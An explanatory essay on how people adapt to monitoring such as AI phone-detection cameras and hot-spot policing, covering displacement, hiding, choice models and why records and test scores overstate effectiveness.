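# How monitored people adapt to AI monitoring, and what this does to its evaluation

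## What changes when monitored people respond to the monitoring

A monitoring system is any arrangement, human or automated, that observes people and records or acts on what it detects, such as police patrols, tax audits, shop cameras or software that scans online posts. Its monitored population is the people whose behaviour it observes, including those who leave its view because of it. Many of them change their behaviour once they know about the system. The change is called strategic adaptation when a person makes it to avoid detection or its consequences, or to gain from the system's rule. Strategic adaptation matters for evaluation because developers usually test a system on behaviour from before anyone had a reason to adapt.

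One example comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where cameras on roadside trailers photograph every passing vehicle. Image-recognition software picks out pictures that seem to show a driver using a phone or somebody without a properly worn seatbelt, human reviewers check them, and Victoria Police decides whom to fine. Fines began in July 2023. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office later examined whether the programme was making the roads safer, and its *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) reports mixed evidence. In the programme's own figures, the share of road users breaking the phone or seatbelt laws fell from 0.69 per cent in July to September 2023 to 0.47 per cent in the same months of 2025. In public surveys, the share of people who reported using a phone barely changed (52 per cent in 2022, 51 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent in 2024), and the share of drivers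 who admitted improper seatbelt use rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per cent.

These figures could both be accurate. The surveys stop a year before the camera series does, and someone who used a phone on every trip and now does so on one trip a month can still truthfully report using one. But drivers may also behave well only near the cameras. They can easily find out where a camera might be. The Victorian Government's *Approved distracted driver and seatbelt detection camera locations* publicly lists more than 350 sites and is updated monthly, though a camera may be at any of them on any day.

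Queensland also has phone-detection cameras. For *I probably feel slightly more invincible*, Truelove, Nicolls and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) talked to 58 drivers there who use apps and devices that reveal enforcement locations. One driver described putting the phone down before a known site and said that a few hundred metres further on, "I sort of pick it up again". Most of those who admitted speeding or using a phone expected to resume once they had passed the site. The study recruited only people who use this technology, so it can't show how common the habit is among drivers in general.

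### What a test on old data can measure

Developers build a detector of this sort from training data, the examples the software learns from, and then check it on test data, separate examples they held back. They then deploy it on live traffic. Suppose engineers test a phone detector on photographs from the year before installation. Many of the offenders in those photographs hold the phone at the ear or above the steering wheel, and the detector finds nearly all of them. Its score is correct for those photographs. A year after installation, some of the same drivers keep the phone in their laps, and nobody has yet checked how often the detector finds phones held there.

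A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers tested a system on and the data it receives in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, starts from the common assumption that the data stay the same between training and use. That assumption can fail even when drivers aren't trying to outwit the system. With images, a change in the light, resolution or background can be enough. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a shift exogenous when its causes lie outside the deployed model, and endogenous when decisions or actions that follow from deployment cause it. A deployment-induced distribution shift is endogenous because the system's own deployment causes the difference between test data and live data.

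A working system usually meets both at once. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), which belongs to a line of research on models that change the data they go on to meet, combines the two sources and uses a weight between 0 and 1 to set their relative strength. Nobody hands an evaluator that weight. To estimate it for a road camera, one would want pictures from similar roads without cameras over the same period. A new style of phone or a dark winter changes both sets of pictures, whereas drivers' reaction to the camera should mainly change one. (Only mainly, because drivers who have switched roads may turn up in the other set.)

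The kind of change drivers make also matters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input means what it did before, from concept shift, in which the relation between input and outcome changes. If half of the phone-using drivers take another road, the camera photographs fewer phones, but a phone at the ear still looks the same. This is covariate shift, and the detector can still judge each picture as well as before. If drivers learn to keep the phone low, that is concept shift. A picture of somebody glancing down with one hand out of sight becomes a sign of an offence, but it meant very little in the pictures the detector learned from.

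Testing on more old photographs would not fix this. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that AI evaluation in general has this problem, because people, institutions and other software react when a system improves, while a fixed benchmark does not. They call the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap. Their position paper argues that the gap should exist but does not measure it in the field. The size of the gap for a given system depends on what the monitored people do.

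### Carrying on, stopping, moving and hiding

Monitored people can carry on as before, stop, move or hide. Those who carry on may not have noticed the system or may not mind the fine. Stopping means that the behaviour ends and nothing equivalent replaces it. Moving means that the behaviour continues out of the system's view. Hiding means that it continues within the monitored area but in a form the system detects less often. Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Police and public perspectives on the use and impacts of technology*, collect examples of hiding from earlier research, such as drivers holding the phone low or covering it with a hand. *The effect of cellphone position on driving and gaze behaviour* cites a figure of about 80 per cent of drivers who report using their phones covertly, and notes that a phone in the lap draws the eyes further from the road. Hiding can therefore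 make the behaviour more dangerous.

Displacement is criminologists' term for unwanted behaviour moving to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. *Step 12*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists these as the five main kinds.

- Place: a driver slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it. Marciano et al. (2015) credit Elvik with naming this the "kangaroo effect" in 1997.
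- Time: drug dealers wait out a police crackdown and start again when it ends.
- Target: robbers who find the banks newly fortified turn to corner stores.
- Method: a burglar who meets new window locks forces the door.
- Offence: somebody who can no longer pass bad cheques takes up another kind of fraud.

Researchers have looked for displacement in the bank and cheque examples and found no evidence of it. When Australian banks fortified their branches, robberies of shops, petrol stations and betting shops showed no sign of rising. New identification procedures in Sweden cut cheque fraud sharply, with no evidence that offenders moved to the obvious alternatives. A police chief who assumes displacement will often be wrong, so it needs checking each time.

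Similar behaviour nearby is also easy to mistake for displacement. It counts as displacement only if the monitoring caused it. In the mid-1980s, police in Newport News, Virginia, closed down a street-corner marijuana market, and some officials said the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. Other officers looked more closely and found that dealers on the second corner sold heroin, that none of the marijuana offenders were there, and that the heroin market was older than the marijuana market.

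Whether monitored people have moved an activity or hidden it depends on what counts as the monitored area, so an evaluator has to define that area before counting anything. When New York police sent narcotics teams into several neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, dealers shifted from the kerb to the foyers of apartment buildings. They had left the monitored area if it covered only the street, but if it covered the whole neighbourhood, they were still inside it and harder to see.

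### Adding up the effects

The direct effect of a monitoring system is the change in incidents at the monitored places or targets. Spillover is any effect, good or bad, on places, times or people outside the monitoring. The total effect is the direct effect plus all the spillovers. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* gives an invented example of three similar areas, only one of which gets the new measure.

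| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 75 | −25 |
| Adjacent | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Distant | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An evaluator who compares the treated area with its neighbour will conclude that crime was going up by 10 anyway, and will credit the measure with preventing 35 crimes. The distant area, which lies outside the offenders' usual range, had no such rise. Using the distant area as the comparison gives a direct effect of −25, a spillover of +10 and a total effect of −15, less than half the first estimate.

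Spillover can also be beneficial. Diffusion of benefits is a reduction that extends beyond the monitored places, times or targets. If crime in the adjacent area had fallen by 10, the total effect would have been −35, but using that area as the comparison would have given −15. A badly chosen comparison area can therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

### Recorded incidents and actual incidents

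All of these sums need actual incidents, and evaluators seldom have them. They have the system's own records. The two are linked by a simple identity:

*recorded incidents = actual incidents in view × detection rate*

The detection rate is the share of actual incidents in view that the system records. The identity is true by definition if every record shows an actual incident. False alarms would add a second term, but human reviewers in Victoria remove many of them. For every 1,000 vehicles that pass a camera, the software sends on 147 images, the reviewers send 7 to the police, and the police issue 6 fines. More hours of filming also put more incidents in view, so a rate per vehicle is a better guide than a raw count.

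A fall in recorded incidents therefore has at least two possible explanations. Fewer incidents may be happening in view, or the system may be recording a smaller share of them. Victoria's recorded rate fell by about a third, and either explanation could account for all of it. Even a real fall in view would not show that people had stopped, because they may have moved out of view. The share recorded can fall because people hide what they are doing or because a lens is dirty.

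*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes much the same distinction for machine-learning models in general, between changes in the population and changes in the pipeline that turns facts about that population into data. In one of its examples, about customer churn, two changes both shift the data that reach the model, but only one makes customers more likely to leave.

Governments tend to publish the number of detections, which is the left-hand side of the identity. According to the Premier of South Australia's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras*, detections fell by 74 per cent during a three-month grace period in 2024, from 1,300 drivers a day to around 350, and then to fewer than 200 a day after six months of fines. The statement calls this a success for deterrence "at these locations". That qualification is right, because there were only five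 locations, and SA Police's *Mobile phone detection camera three month expiation update* notes that all of them had warning signs. The figures are decent evidence that drivers put their phones down at those five sites, but much weaker evidence about the rest of Adelaide.

To choose between the explanations, an evaluator needs an independent outcome measure, one that tracks the behaviour or its harm and does not depend on the monitoring system's own detections. Victoria's surveys are one, though they rely on self-reporting. Crashes linked to phones or seatbelts would be another, but VAGO found that the department in charge had collected no baseline data on them. Deaths from all road accidents rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, but they have too many other causes to show which explanation is right.

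### Why most of the evidence comes from older kinds of monitoring

Criminologists have been measuring these responses for decades. *Step 12* cites a Dutch review of 55 studies of displacement. Of these, 22 found no evidence of it. In the other 33, only some of the crime seemed to have moved, and the displaced crime never equalled the crime prevented. The economics of enforcement, which studies how people respond to the chance of getting caught and the penalty for it, adds evidence from audits and fines. The tax data are unusually good because the US tax authority has audited a random sample of taxpayers, which gives a picture of evasion that doesn't depend on whom the auditors already suspected.

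Evaluations of AI systems rarely have anything comparable to the tax sample. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that developers benchmark most automated decision systems for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold the systems to good outcomes once they are in use. Even the accuracy can be doubtful. Evaluators often score tools that predict reoffending against re-arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. The scores are therefore affected by the detection rate, a problem that Liu and colleagues trace in criminology back to 1967.

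Still, a finding about patrol officers may not hold for image-recognition software, which can cover far more drivers. *Police and public perspectives* reports that Queensland police issued 13,847 fines for phone use at the wheel in 2019, while the state's phone-detection cameras led to 119,862 in their first year. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the software also cut the number of cases needing human review by 98 per cent. If monitoring takes that much less human work, an agency can also watch the places people would have moved to. Some of them might then stop, while others might put more effort into hiding.

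The visibility of monitoring could change the results in either direction, since people can't respond to a system they haven't noticed. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* (2026), the plan for a randomised trial, describes a pilot in which most passengers never saw the inspector's camera, so the researchers have added a version with a conspicuous badge. New South Wales put warning signs back around its mobile speed cameras, two before each camera vehicle and one after, and fines dropped to one for every 1,663 vehicles, according to the NSW Government's *Fines plummet on return of warning signs for mobile speed cameras*. Software that scans messages or payments has no visible equipment or warning signs, so people may take longer to work out what it reacts to.

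In Victoria, the first phase of an independent evaluation found automated enforcement cameras effective at catching offences on a large scale. It also found some evidence that they change an individual offender's behaviour less than a fine from a police officer or an appearance in court does.

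## How a person chooses between stopping, moving, hiding and carrying on

Economists have a standard account of why people break rules, and it needs only two additions to cover moving and hiding. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources for something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker meant the account to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder.

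Suppose that a person gains *b* from an act, that a monitoring system detects the act with probability *d*, and that detection brings a penalty *F*. Stopping is worth 0. Carrying on openly is worth *b − dF* on average. (Becker's own formula also allows for people who like or dislike risk. This is the version for somebody who cares only about the average.)

The first addition is moving. For a cost *m*, the person can do the same thing out of the system's view, which is worth *b − m*. The cost includes whatever makes the alternative worse, such as a detour, a delay or a less profitable street corner. The second addition is hiding. For a cost *h*, the person can stay put and lower the probability of detection to *d′*, which is worth *b − h − d′F*. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, worked out an early model in which offenders can pay to lower their chance of being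 caught. With both additions, the person takes the largest of:

*0, b − dF, b − m, b − h − d′F*

### Four drivers and a camera

Suppose a camera on a road catches 80 per cent of drivers who hold a phone openly and 10 per cent of those who hold it low, and the fine is $100. Four drivers each want to make a call on that road. All amounts below are in dollars.

| Driver | *b* | *m* | *h* | Stop | Carry on openly | Move | Hide |
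|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 20 | 40 | 50 | **0** | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Mona | 60 | 30 | 50 | 0 | −20 | **30** | 0 |
| Hugh | 60 | 70 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −10 | **30** |
| Carl | 120 | 100 | 90 | 0 | **40** | 20 | 20 |

Sam stops, Mona moves to another road, Hugh hides the phone and Carl carries on openly.

A quicker way to get these answers is to compare only what the driver loses by each method, because the value of the call, *b*, is the same for all of them. The loss is 80 for calling openly, *m* for moving and *h* + 10 for hiding. Each driver finds the method with the smallest loss and uses it if the call is worth more than that loss. Sam's smallest loss is 40, for a detour, and the call is worth only 20, so Sam doesn't call.

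A better camera doesn't necessarily stop more calls. If this one caught only 25 per cent of openly held phones, the expected penalty for calling openly would be 25, and Mona, Hugh and Carl would all do it. When the detection rate rises to 80 per cent, Mona takes another road and Hugh hides his phone in his lap, but three of the four drivers still make their calls. Four other drivers, with longer detours and less skill at hiding their phones, might all have stopped calling.

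### From four drivers to 1,000 incidents

Now suppose a larger group of drivers has 1,000 incidents a month. If nobody reacted to the camera, it would record about 800 of them. Suppose instead that 300 stop, 350 move to other roads, 200 continue with the phone held low and 150 continue openly.

| Response | Incidents | Expected records if nobody reacts | Expected records after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
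| Stop | 300 | 240 | 0 |
| Move | 350 | 280 | 0 |
| Hide | 200 | 160 | 20 |
| Carry on openly | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 140 |

Recorded incidents fall by 82.5 per cent, from 800 to 140, while actual incidents fall by 30 per cent, from 1,000 to 700. People who stopped account for only 240 of the 660 fewer recorded incidents.

The detection rate on site has changed too, from 80 to 40 per cent, because the camera now records 140 of the 350 incidents in its view. A test on old photographs would still give 80 per cent.

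Baha (2022) poses the same puzzle in *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive criminals*, where a decision maker doubles the monitoring and sees detected fraud go down. The records reveal little about how much of a fall is a real reduction and how much is a change of methods. If 825 of the 1,000 incidents had stopped and the other 175 had continued openly, the camera would have recorded 140. It would also have recorded 140 if none had stopped and drivers had hidden the phone in about 943 and held it openly in the other 57. Even an evaluator who knew both detection rates exactly could not tell where the real reduction lay between nothing and 82.5 per cent.

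### What makes people move

A person moves when the cost of moving (*m*) is less than each of the following: the value of the act (*b*), the expected penalty for carrying on (*dF*), and the total cost of hiding (*h + d′F*).

Easy alternatives therefore matter most. In 1970, Britain began requiring steering column locks in new cars. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars fell from 20.9 per cent of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves took older cars instead. An older car without a steering lock may have been parked a few metres away, which would put *m* close to zero. The guide describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least in the short run.

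Alternatives are often harder to use than they look on a map. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, the Dutch review of 55 studies, notes that offenders are most likely to switch to targets they already know, or to ones that offer and require similar things to the original. Time can be just as restrictive. Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, gives the example of a young offender who is at school all day. If prevention removes the opportunities between 3 and 6 pm, that offender has few other hours in which to offend.

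A strong motive raises displacement because some people who would have stopped move instead. If Sam's call were worth 50 dollars rather than 20, Sam would take the 40-dollar detour. Once a motive is strong enough to justify the detour, strengthening it further makes no difference. Carl has the strongest motive of the four but doesn't move, because the detour costs more than the expected fine.

Narrow coverage lowers *m* by leaving an unwatched place nearby. If the authorities also put cameras on the neighbouring roads, and this raised *m* for Mona's detour to 70, moving would be worth −10 to her. Hiding and stopping would both be worth 0, so with wider coverage she might stop making the call or might just hide the phone.

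Visible monitoring gives people a reason to respond, but it also makes itself easier to avoid by showing them where its coverage ends. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Optimal law enforcement with sophisticated and naïve offenders*, allow for this in one version of their model, where announcing an enforcement effort makes it less effective. They mention a New York City policy of making police surveillance tools more transparent, which officials feared would make the tools less effective. Signs saying that cameras may be anywhere in a city would give people a reason to stop without telling them where to go, at least until they learned where the cameras tended to be.

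### Why a heavier penalty can lead to more hiding

Raising the fine can reduce the number of people who carry on openly, but it may not stop any calls. Doubling it to $200 raises the price of calling openly from $80 to $160, but it raises the price of hiding by only $10 and doesn't change the price of moving. Carl switches to moving, Mona still moves and Hugh still hides, so all three still make their calls. No fine would stop Mona or Carl, because each can move out of view for less than the call is worth. Hugh would stop only if the fine went above $400.

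In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) uses the term "detection avoidance principle" for the idea that a penalty discourages a violation but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on not getting caught. A longer sentence for securities fraud, for instance, deters some fraud but gives the remaining fraudsters a stronger reason to conceal theirs. One response is to punish the concealment, as the US Sentencing Commission did after the Enron scandal when it effectively doubled the sentence for substantially obstructive acts. Sanchirico objects that this creates the same problem again, because people who still destroy evidence then have more reason to hide that they did.

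Sanchirico would rather make concealment difficult, by designing investigations that exploit people's limited memory and attention and the fragility of their agreements with one another. In the driver example, this means raising *h* or *d′*. Hugh would stop if hiding cost more than 50, or if a new camera angle caught more than 40 per cent of phones held low. Either change would work on him because he has no easy detour. Developers can also try to raise *d′* by retraining the software on the new behaviour, but people may then adapt again, a problem that computer scientists study as strategic classification.

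So far a heavier penalty has failed to reduce offending but has never increased it. When only one act is at stake, a heavier penalty can't increase offending, because it makes no option more attractive. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that heavier penalties can increase crime when offenders can invest in avoidance. Baha (2022), in *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud*, reaches a similar result for a fraudster who can privately develop a technology for hiding. Too much deterrence of detectable fraud leads the fraudster to invest in that technology, the inspector invests in response, and average fraud can rise.

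A small example shows one way this could happen. A clerk has three chances a year to commit fraud, worth 120, 60 and 40, and cannot move the fraud elsewhere. Spending 160 once on hiding would cut the probability of detection from 0.8 to 0.1 for all three. With a penalty of 100, the clerk does best to commit only the first fraud, openly, which is worth 120 − 80 = 40. Hiding all three would be worth 220 − 30 − 160 = 30. If the penalty rises to 130, the open fraud is worth only 16 and hiding all three is worth 21, so the clerk pays for the hiding and commits all three. The number of frauds triples, while the expected number of detections falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Langlais, extending Malik's model, likewise finds that a more repressive policy can produce fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes.

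These results show what can happen in a model. How often it happens in practice depends on how hard it is to hide and how well hiding works, and theory alone can't settle either.

### The older view that offending simply relocates

Many people who expect displacement view offenders differently. Following the criminologist Steven Lab, Andresen lists four assumptions behind their view: offenders need to commit a certain number of offences; they are willing to change place, time, method or target; they act rationally; and alternatives are available. The first assumption implies that offenders need crime as a diabetic needs insulin, in a fixed quantity and no matter what it takes to get it.

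In the choice model, this removes Sam's option to stop, which had a value of 0. Sam then takes the least bad of the remaining options and moves, at a loss of 20. All four calls go ahead. If the 300 incidents that stopped in the larger example had moved as well, there would still be 1,000 incidents a month and the camera would still record 140.

Andresen notes that the assumptions conflict. Offenders who move because a place has become riskier are responding to risk, so they should give up if the risk gets high enough everywhere they could go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that even committed offenders adjust. Drug addicts use less, or use something they like less, when supply is cut, and there's no reason to think that a bank robber must earn a fixed amount. When the authorities closed streets and increased policing in London's Finsbury Park, there was little evidence that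 sex workers moved to nearby areas. Researchers found that many weren't deeply committed to the work, and many seem to have given it up.

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, instead treat offending as the outcome of choices. They analyse each type of offence by its "choice-structuring properties", which Andresen explains as the payoffs and risks that an offender weighs up. On this view, displacement has to be predicted case by case. It should be common where another offence offers a similar payoff for similar trouble, and rare where none does.

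The evidence fits this view better. Under the older view, displacement should be complete everywhere, but the Dutch review found no case of complete displacement. Studies tend to miss some displacement, though. Andresen imagines a neighbourhood where crimes fall from ten to five while five of the eight neighbouring areas each go from five to six. All five crimes have moved, but one extra crime in each area would probably not stand out from ordinary variation.

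### People who don't work it out

One objection is that hardly anybody calculates this way. Offenders may be drunk, angry, acting out of habit or wrong about the risk. Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, accepts that the rational-choice approach helps to reduce theft and other crimes committed for gain, but argues that it works much less well for "expressive" crimes such as drunken assault and hoax emergency calls. He cites Exum, who studied alcohol, anger and violent decisions and concluded that the model may explain only "cool-headed" behaviour. Farrell (2010), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Its Discontents*, replied that situational prevention, which makes an offence harder or riskier to commit in a particular place, applies to expressive crimes too.

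Becker had already denied that the theory requires perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, so it can cover people who calculate roughly. It doesn't cover someone who never considers the camera, and Andresen reasonably concludes that such a person will go on offending as before. People may well fight outside a pub in full view of a camera, whereas a tax evader has months to think. Phone use at the wheel probably falls in between, since a driver can plan a route around a camera but may also reach for a buzzing phone without thinking.

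Impulsive people can also be easy to stop. After Germany began enforcing its motorcycle helmet law in 1980, a thief without a helmet was easy to spot, and motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 a year to about 50,000 by 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts were lower at the end of the period than at the start. A determined thief could have brought a helmet, so the size of the drop suggests that many of the thefts were unplanned and that many would-be thieves didn't bother to find another way.

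Being ill-informed has less predictable effects. Buechel and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents put the chance of arrest for burglary at 37.9 per cent, when it was actually 14.2, and for murder at 51.9 per cent, when it was 90.2. If the penalty were 100, someone who believed the burglary figure would expect a penalty of 37.9 on average rather than 14.2, and would pass up a burglary worth 30. Buechel and colleagues divide potential offenders into sophisticates, who know the true risk, and naïves, who go by a fixed impression of it. If enough naïves overestimate the risk, an authority can do best by putting little effort into enforcement and keeping quiet about it. Evidence on how monitoring affects perceived detection probabilities is sparse, according to Makofske's *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*.

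Applied to the 1,000 incidents, the different assumptions about people give these results:

| Assumption | Actual incidents | Recorded incidents | Detection rate on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Offenders have to offend, so those who would have stopped move | 1,000 | 140 | 40% |
| Offenders choose among all four options | 700 | 140 | 40% |
| Half choose and half don't react | 850 | 470 | 70% |

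The camera's records can't distinguish the second row from the third, because the 300 incidents either happened on other roads or didn't happen at all. Telling the two apart requires counting incidents on the other roads. In the fourth row, the camera performs much closer to its test score because half of the drivers still behave as they did in the old photographs. Some of them will find out about the camera later, perhaps when a fine arrives in the post, and the figures will then move towards those in the second or third row.

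## Moving to other places in response to hot-spot policing

Hot-spot policing puts extra police in the small places where crime is most common, such as a street corner, a bar or a single block. A few such places can account for a large share of a city's crime. In Bogotá, 2 per cent of the streets had all of the murders and a quarter of all other reported crime between 2012 and 2015. Extra patrols in hot spots could prevent a lot of crime cheaply, unless offenders commit their crimes nearby instead.

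To find out whether they do, an evaluator usually draws a ring around each patrolled place, often one or two blocks wide, and another around each of several similar places that got no extra patrols. If crime rises more in the rings around the patrolled places, some of it has probably moved there. If it falls more, the benefits have probably spread. (Some evaluators combine the change in the ring and the change in the patrolled place into one ratio, the weighted displacement quotient.)

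### What the reviews found

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, is the largest collection of this evidence. It covers 65 studies containing 78 separate tests, and researchers reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder in 62 of those tests. They assigned the extra policing at random in 27 of the studies. Of the 65 studies, 51 came from the United States.

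The review measures effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between treated and comparison places by the standard deviation, a measure of how much such places vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. The average effect in the patrolled places was 0.132, and it was lower in the randomised studies (0.109) than in the others (0.171).

Only 46 of the 78 tests measured spillover, and 40 of those had enough data to calculate an effect. Crime in the surrounding rings also fell, with an average effect of 0.086. The results leaned towards diffusion of benefits in 29 tests and towards displacement in 11. If the patrols had no effect on the rings and the tests were independent, 29 or more would lean towards diffusion by chance less than once in 200 tries. The only statistically significant displacement was in Philadelphia, where police started patrolling violent areas on foot.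 Violent street crime fell by 23 per cent in those areas, which outweighed the rise nearby. An earlier Campbell review of geographically focused policing more broadly, by Bowers and colleagues (2011), also found diffusion more often than displacement.

There is some reason to discount these averages. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.200 at the patrolled places, against 0.060 for reports, theses and other less visible work. A standard correction for missing studies lowers the overall average only from 0.132 to 0.103, so the bias seems mild. A preference for favourable results could affect what researchers publish about the rings, which these figures exclude. Most tests also covered only adjacent blocks, and Braga and colleagues warn that displaced crime can occur outside the areas and offence types that researchers count.

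### Why offenders in Jersey City stayed put

Most researchers set out to measure what happened at the hot spot and looked at the ring around it afterwards. *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006), a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, was mainly about displacement. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) later summarised it.

The researchers chose one site with a lot of prostitution and one with a lot of drug dealing and violence, partly because people who offend for money should feel pressure to carry on. The surrounding blocks had to have enough crime for a decrease to be detectable, but not so much that an increase would go unnoticed. Neither site could have a physical boundary that would stop people from moving. A third site, for burglary, was dropped because the police didn't carry out the plan consistently. The researchers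 drew two rings around each site, one for the adjacent blocks and one for those further out. Officers carried maps of the target areas and had to justify any arrest they made in the rings.

The policing was intense. At the drug site, nine narcotics officers worked an area that previously had two, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 violent offenders. At the prostitution site, police ran seven operations against clients and put a fence around a wooded area.

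To measure outcomes independently, 12 trained observers made 6,129 observations of 20 minutes each, watching one block at a time and counting what they saw.

In the first month, observed prostitution at the target site fell by almost 70 per cent, from about three events per observation to one. After an adjustment for citywide trends, it also fell by 63 per cent in the inner ring and 55 per cent in the outer one. Observed drug activity at the other site fell by 55 per cent in the first month. In the rings around it, the adjusted falls ranged from 33 to 80 per cent, but they weren't statistically significant at the 5 per cent level because there was so little drug activity there to begin with.

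The researchers also interviewed 98 people police had arrested at the two sites. Only three prostitutes and six of the 51 people from the drug site said they had moved. Most offenders lived nearby and felt safer where they knew people. Dealers also expected violence if they tried to sell on somebody else's corner. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said. In the choice model, the cost of moving (*m*) was high, even though an unpatrolled block was a minute's walk away.

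The interviews probably understate movement, however, because all of the interviewees had been caught in the target areas. Anyone who left early and stayed away was less likely to be among them. The study also had no comparison sites, only the citywide adjustment. Offenders fairly often stayed in the area and changed their methods. Some prostitutes began arranging to meet clients in advance, which kept them off the street and out of the observers' sight, so some of the 70 per cent fall may reflect activity that continued unseen.

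### A small increase on many streets in Bogotá

Ten years later, Bogotá ran a much larger trial, described in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017). The researchers worked with the city to choose 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, and randomly assigned 756 of them to eight months of extra patrols. Satellite tracking of the officers showed that they patrolled each of these segments for about 169 minutes a day, compared with 92 minutes for the others in the trial. The city also repaired street lights and cleared rubbish on 201 randomly chosen segments, some of which had the extra patrols.

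So many streets were patrolled that crime could easily have moved to the comparison streets. The researchers therefore grouped the unpatrolled streets by their distance from the nearest patrolled street: up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They could then compare both the patrolled streets and those nearby with the most distant group.

According to the 2018 revision of the paper, crime on the patrolled streets fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Streets that got both the patrols and the municipal services had 57 per cent less reported crime. But crime seemed to rise slightly on nearby streets, and there were 77,848 segments within 250 metres. The researchers' best estimate was that, overall, the two programmes had increased reported crime in the city by about 1,000 incidents, or 2.6 per cent. This comes to roughly one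 extra crime for every 78 nearby segments over eight months, which is too small an increase for residents to notice or for a study of two or three dozen hot spots to detect.

The 90 per cent confidence interval for the total is wide and includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish that crime rose. It gives firmer evidence against a large fall in crime. The 2018 revision of the paper rules out a citywide fall of more than 1 to 2 per cent, and a later version (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit at 2 to 3 per cent.

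The results also differed by type of crime. Property crime rose by an estimated 1,384 incidents across the city, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Violent crime fell by an estimated 369, which wasn't significant. Blattman and colleagues estimated in their 2018 revision that homicides and sexual assaults fell by 7 per cent, and in the 2019 version that homicide and rape fell by 5 per cent, a result they call suggestive. They suggest that a thief who wants money will look for it on another street, whereas two drunk people who don't fight tonight may never fight. According to the mayor's office, 81 per cent of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights.

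The Campbell reviewers made two criticisms of the trial. The first was that the patrolled and comparison streets were often close together, so the patrols could have affected both. Distance bands were meant to solve this problem, but over half of all street segments in Bogotá lie within 250 metres of the trial's streets, and those further out may differ in other ways. The second criticism, that the trial mixed up violent and property crime, matters more for interpreting the results. Blattman and colleagues counted robbery as a property crime even when it was violent, so the "property crime" that seemed to move included muggings.

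Braga had already run three evaluations that found hot-spot policing effective, and the Campbell review acknowledges that contradicting them might be uncomfortable. *Micro Places*, a set of summaries from CEBCP, a research centre at George Mason University, rates the published Bogotá trial "very rigorous" and its effects "mixed".

### Montevideo's robberies and a city with patrol software

A police programme that began in Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, in April 2016 mainly targeted robbery. Officers who volunteered were paid extra to patrol selected streets, mostly on foot at first, and the authorities redrew the map several times. *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies* (Cabrera, Cid and Veneri, 2026) divides the city into cells 200 metres square and compares the cells that joined the programme with cells that never did. In the first four weeks, police presence in the newly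 added cells rose by 48 per cent, or about 109 minutes a day, and robberies fell by 23 per cent.

The study used four changes to the map of patrolled cells in 2018 to test for displacement. Weekly robberies fell by 0.102 per newly patrolled cell. They fell by 0.010 in neighboring cells, which is indistinguishable from no change.

That estimate does not rule out some displacement. Its standard error is 0.015, so an increase of up to about 0.02 robberies a week in each adjacent cell would be consistent with the data. The analysis included 711 adjacent cells for 255 newly patrolled ones, and an increase of that size in every adjacent cell would have cancelled about half of the reduction. It is therefore unlikely that all of the robberies moved next door, but a substantial minority could have. Pooling all ten changes to the map gives a more precise estimate, which also shows no increase.

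Another limit is that the authorities chose the cells, so the comparison isn't random. Adjacent cells also got about an extra hour of police presence a week, which may have discouraged some robbers from moving there. And four weeks may be too short for robbers to find a new place. Robberies did stay lower for six months in cells that remained in the programme, but the authorities also chose which cells remained.

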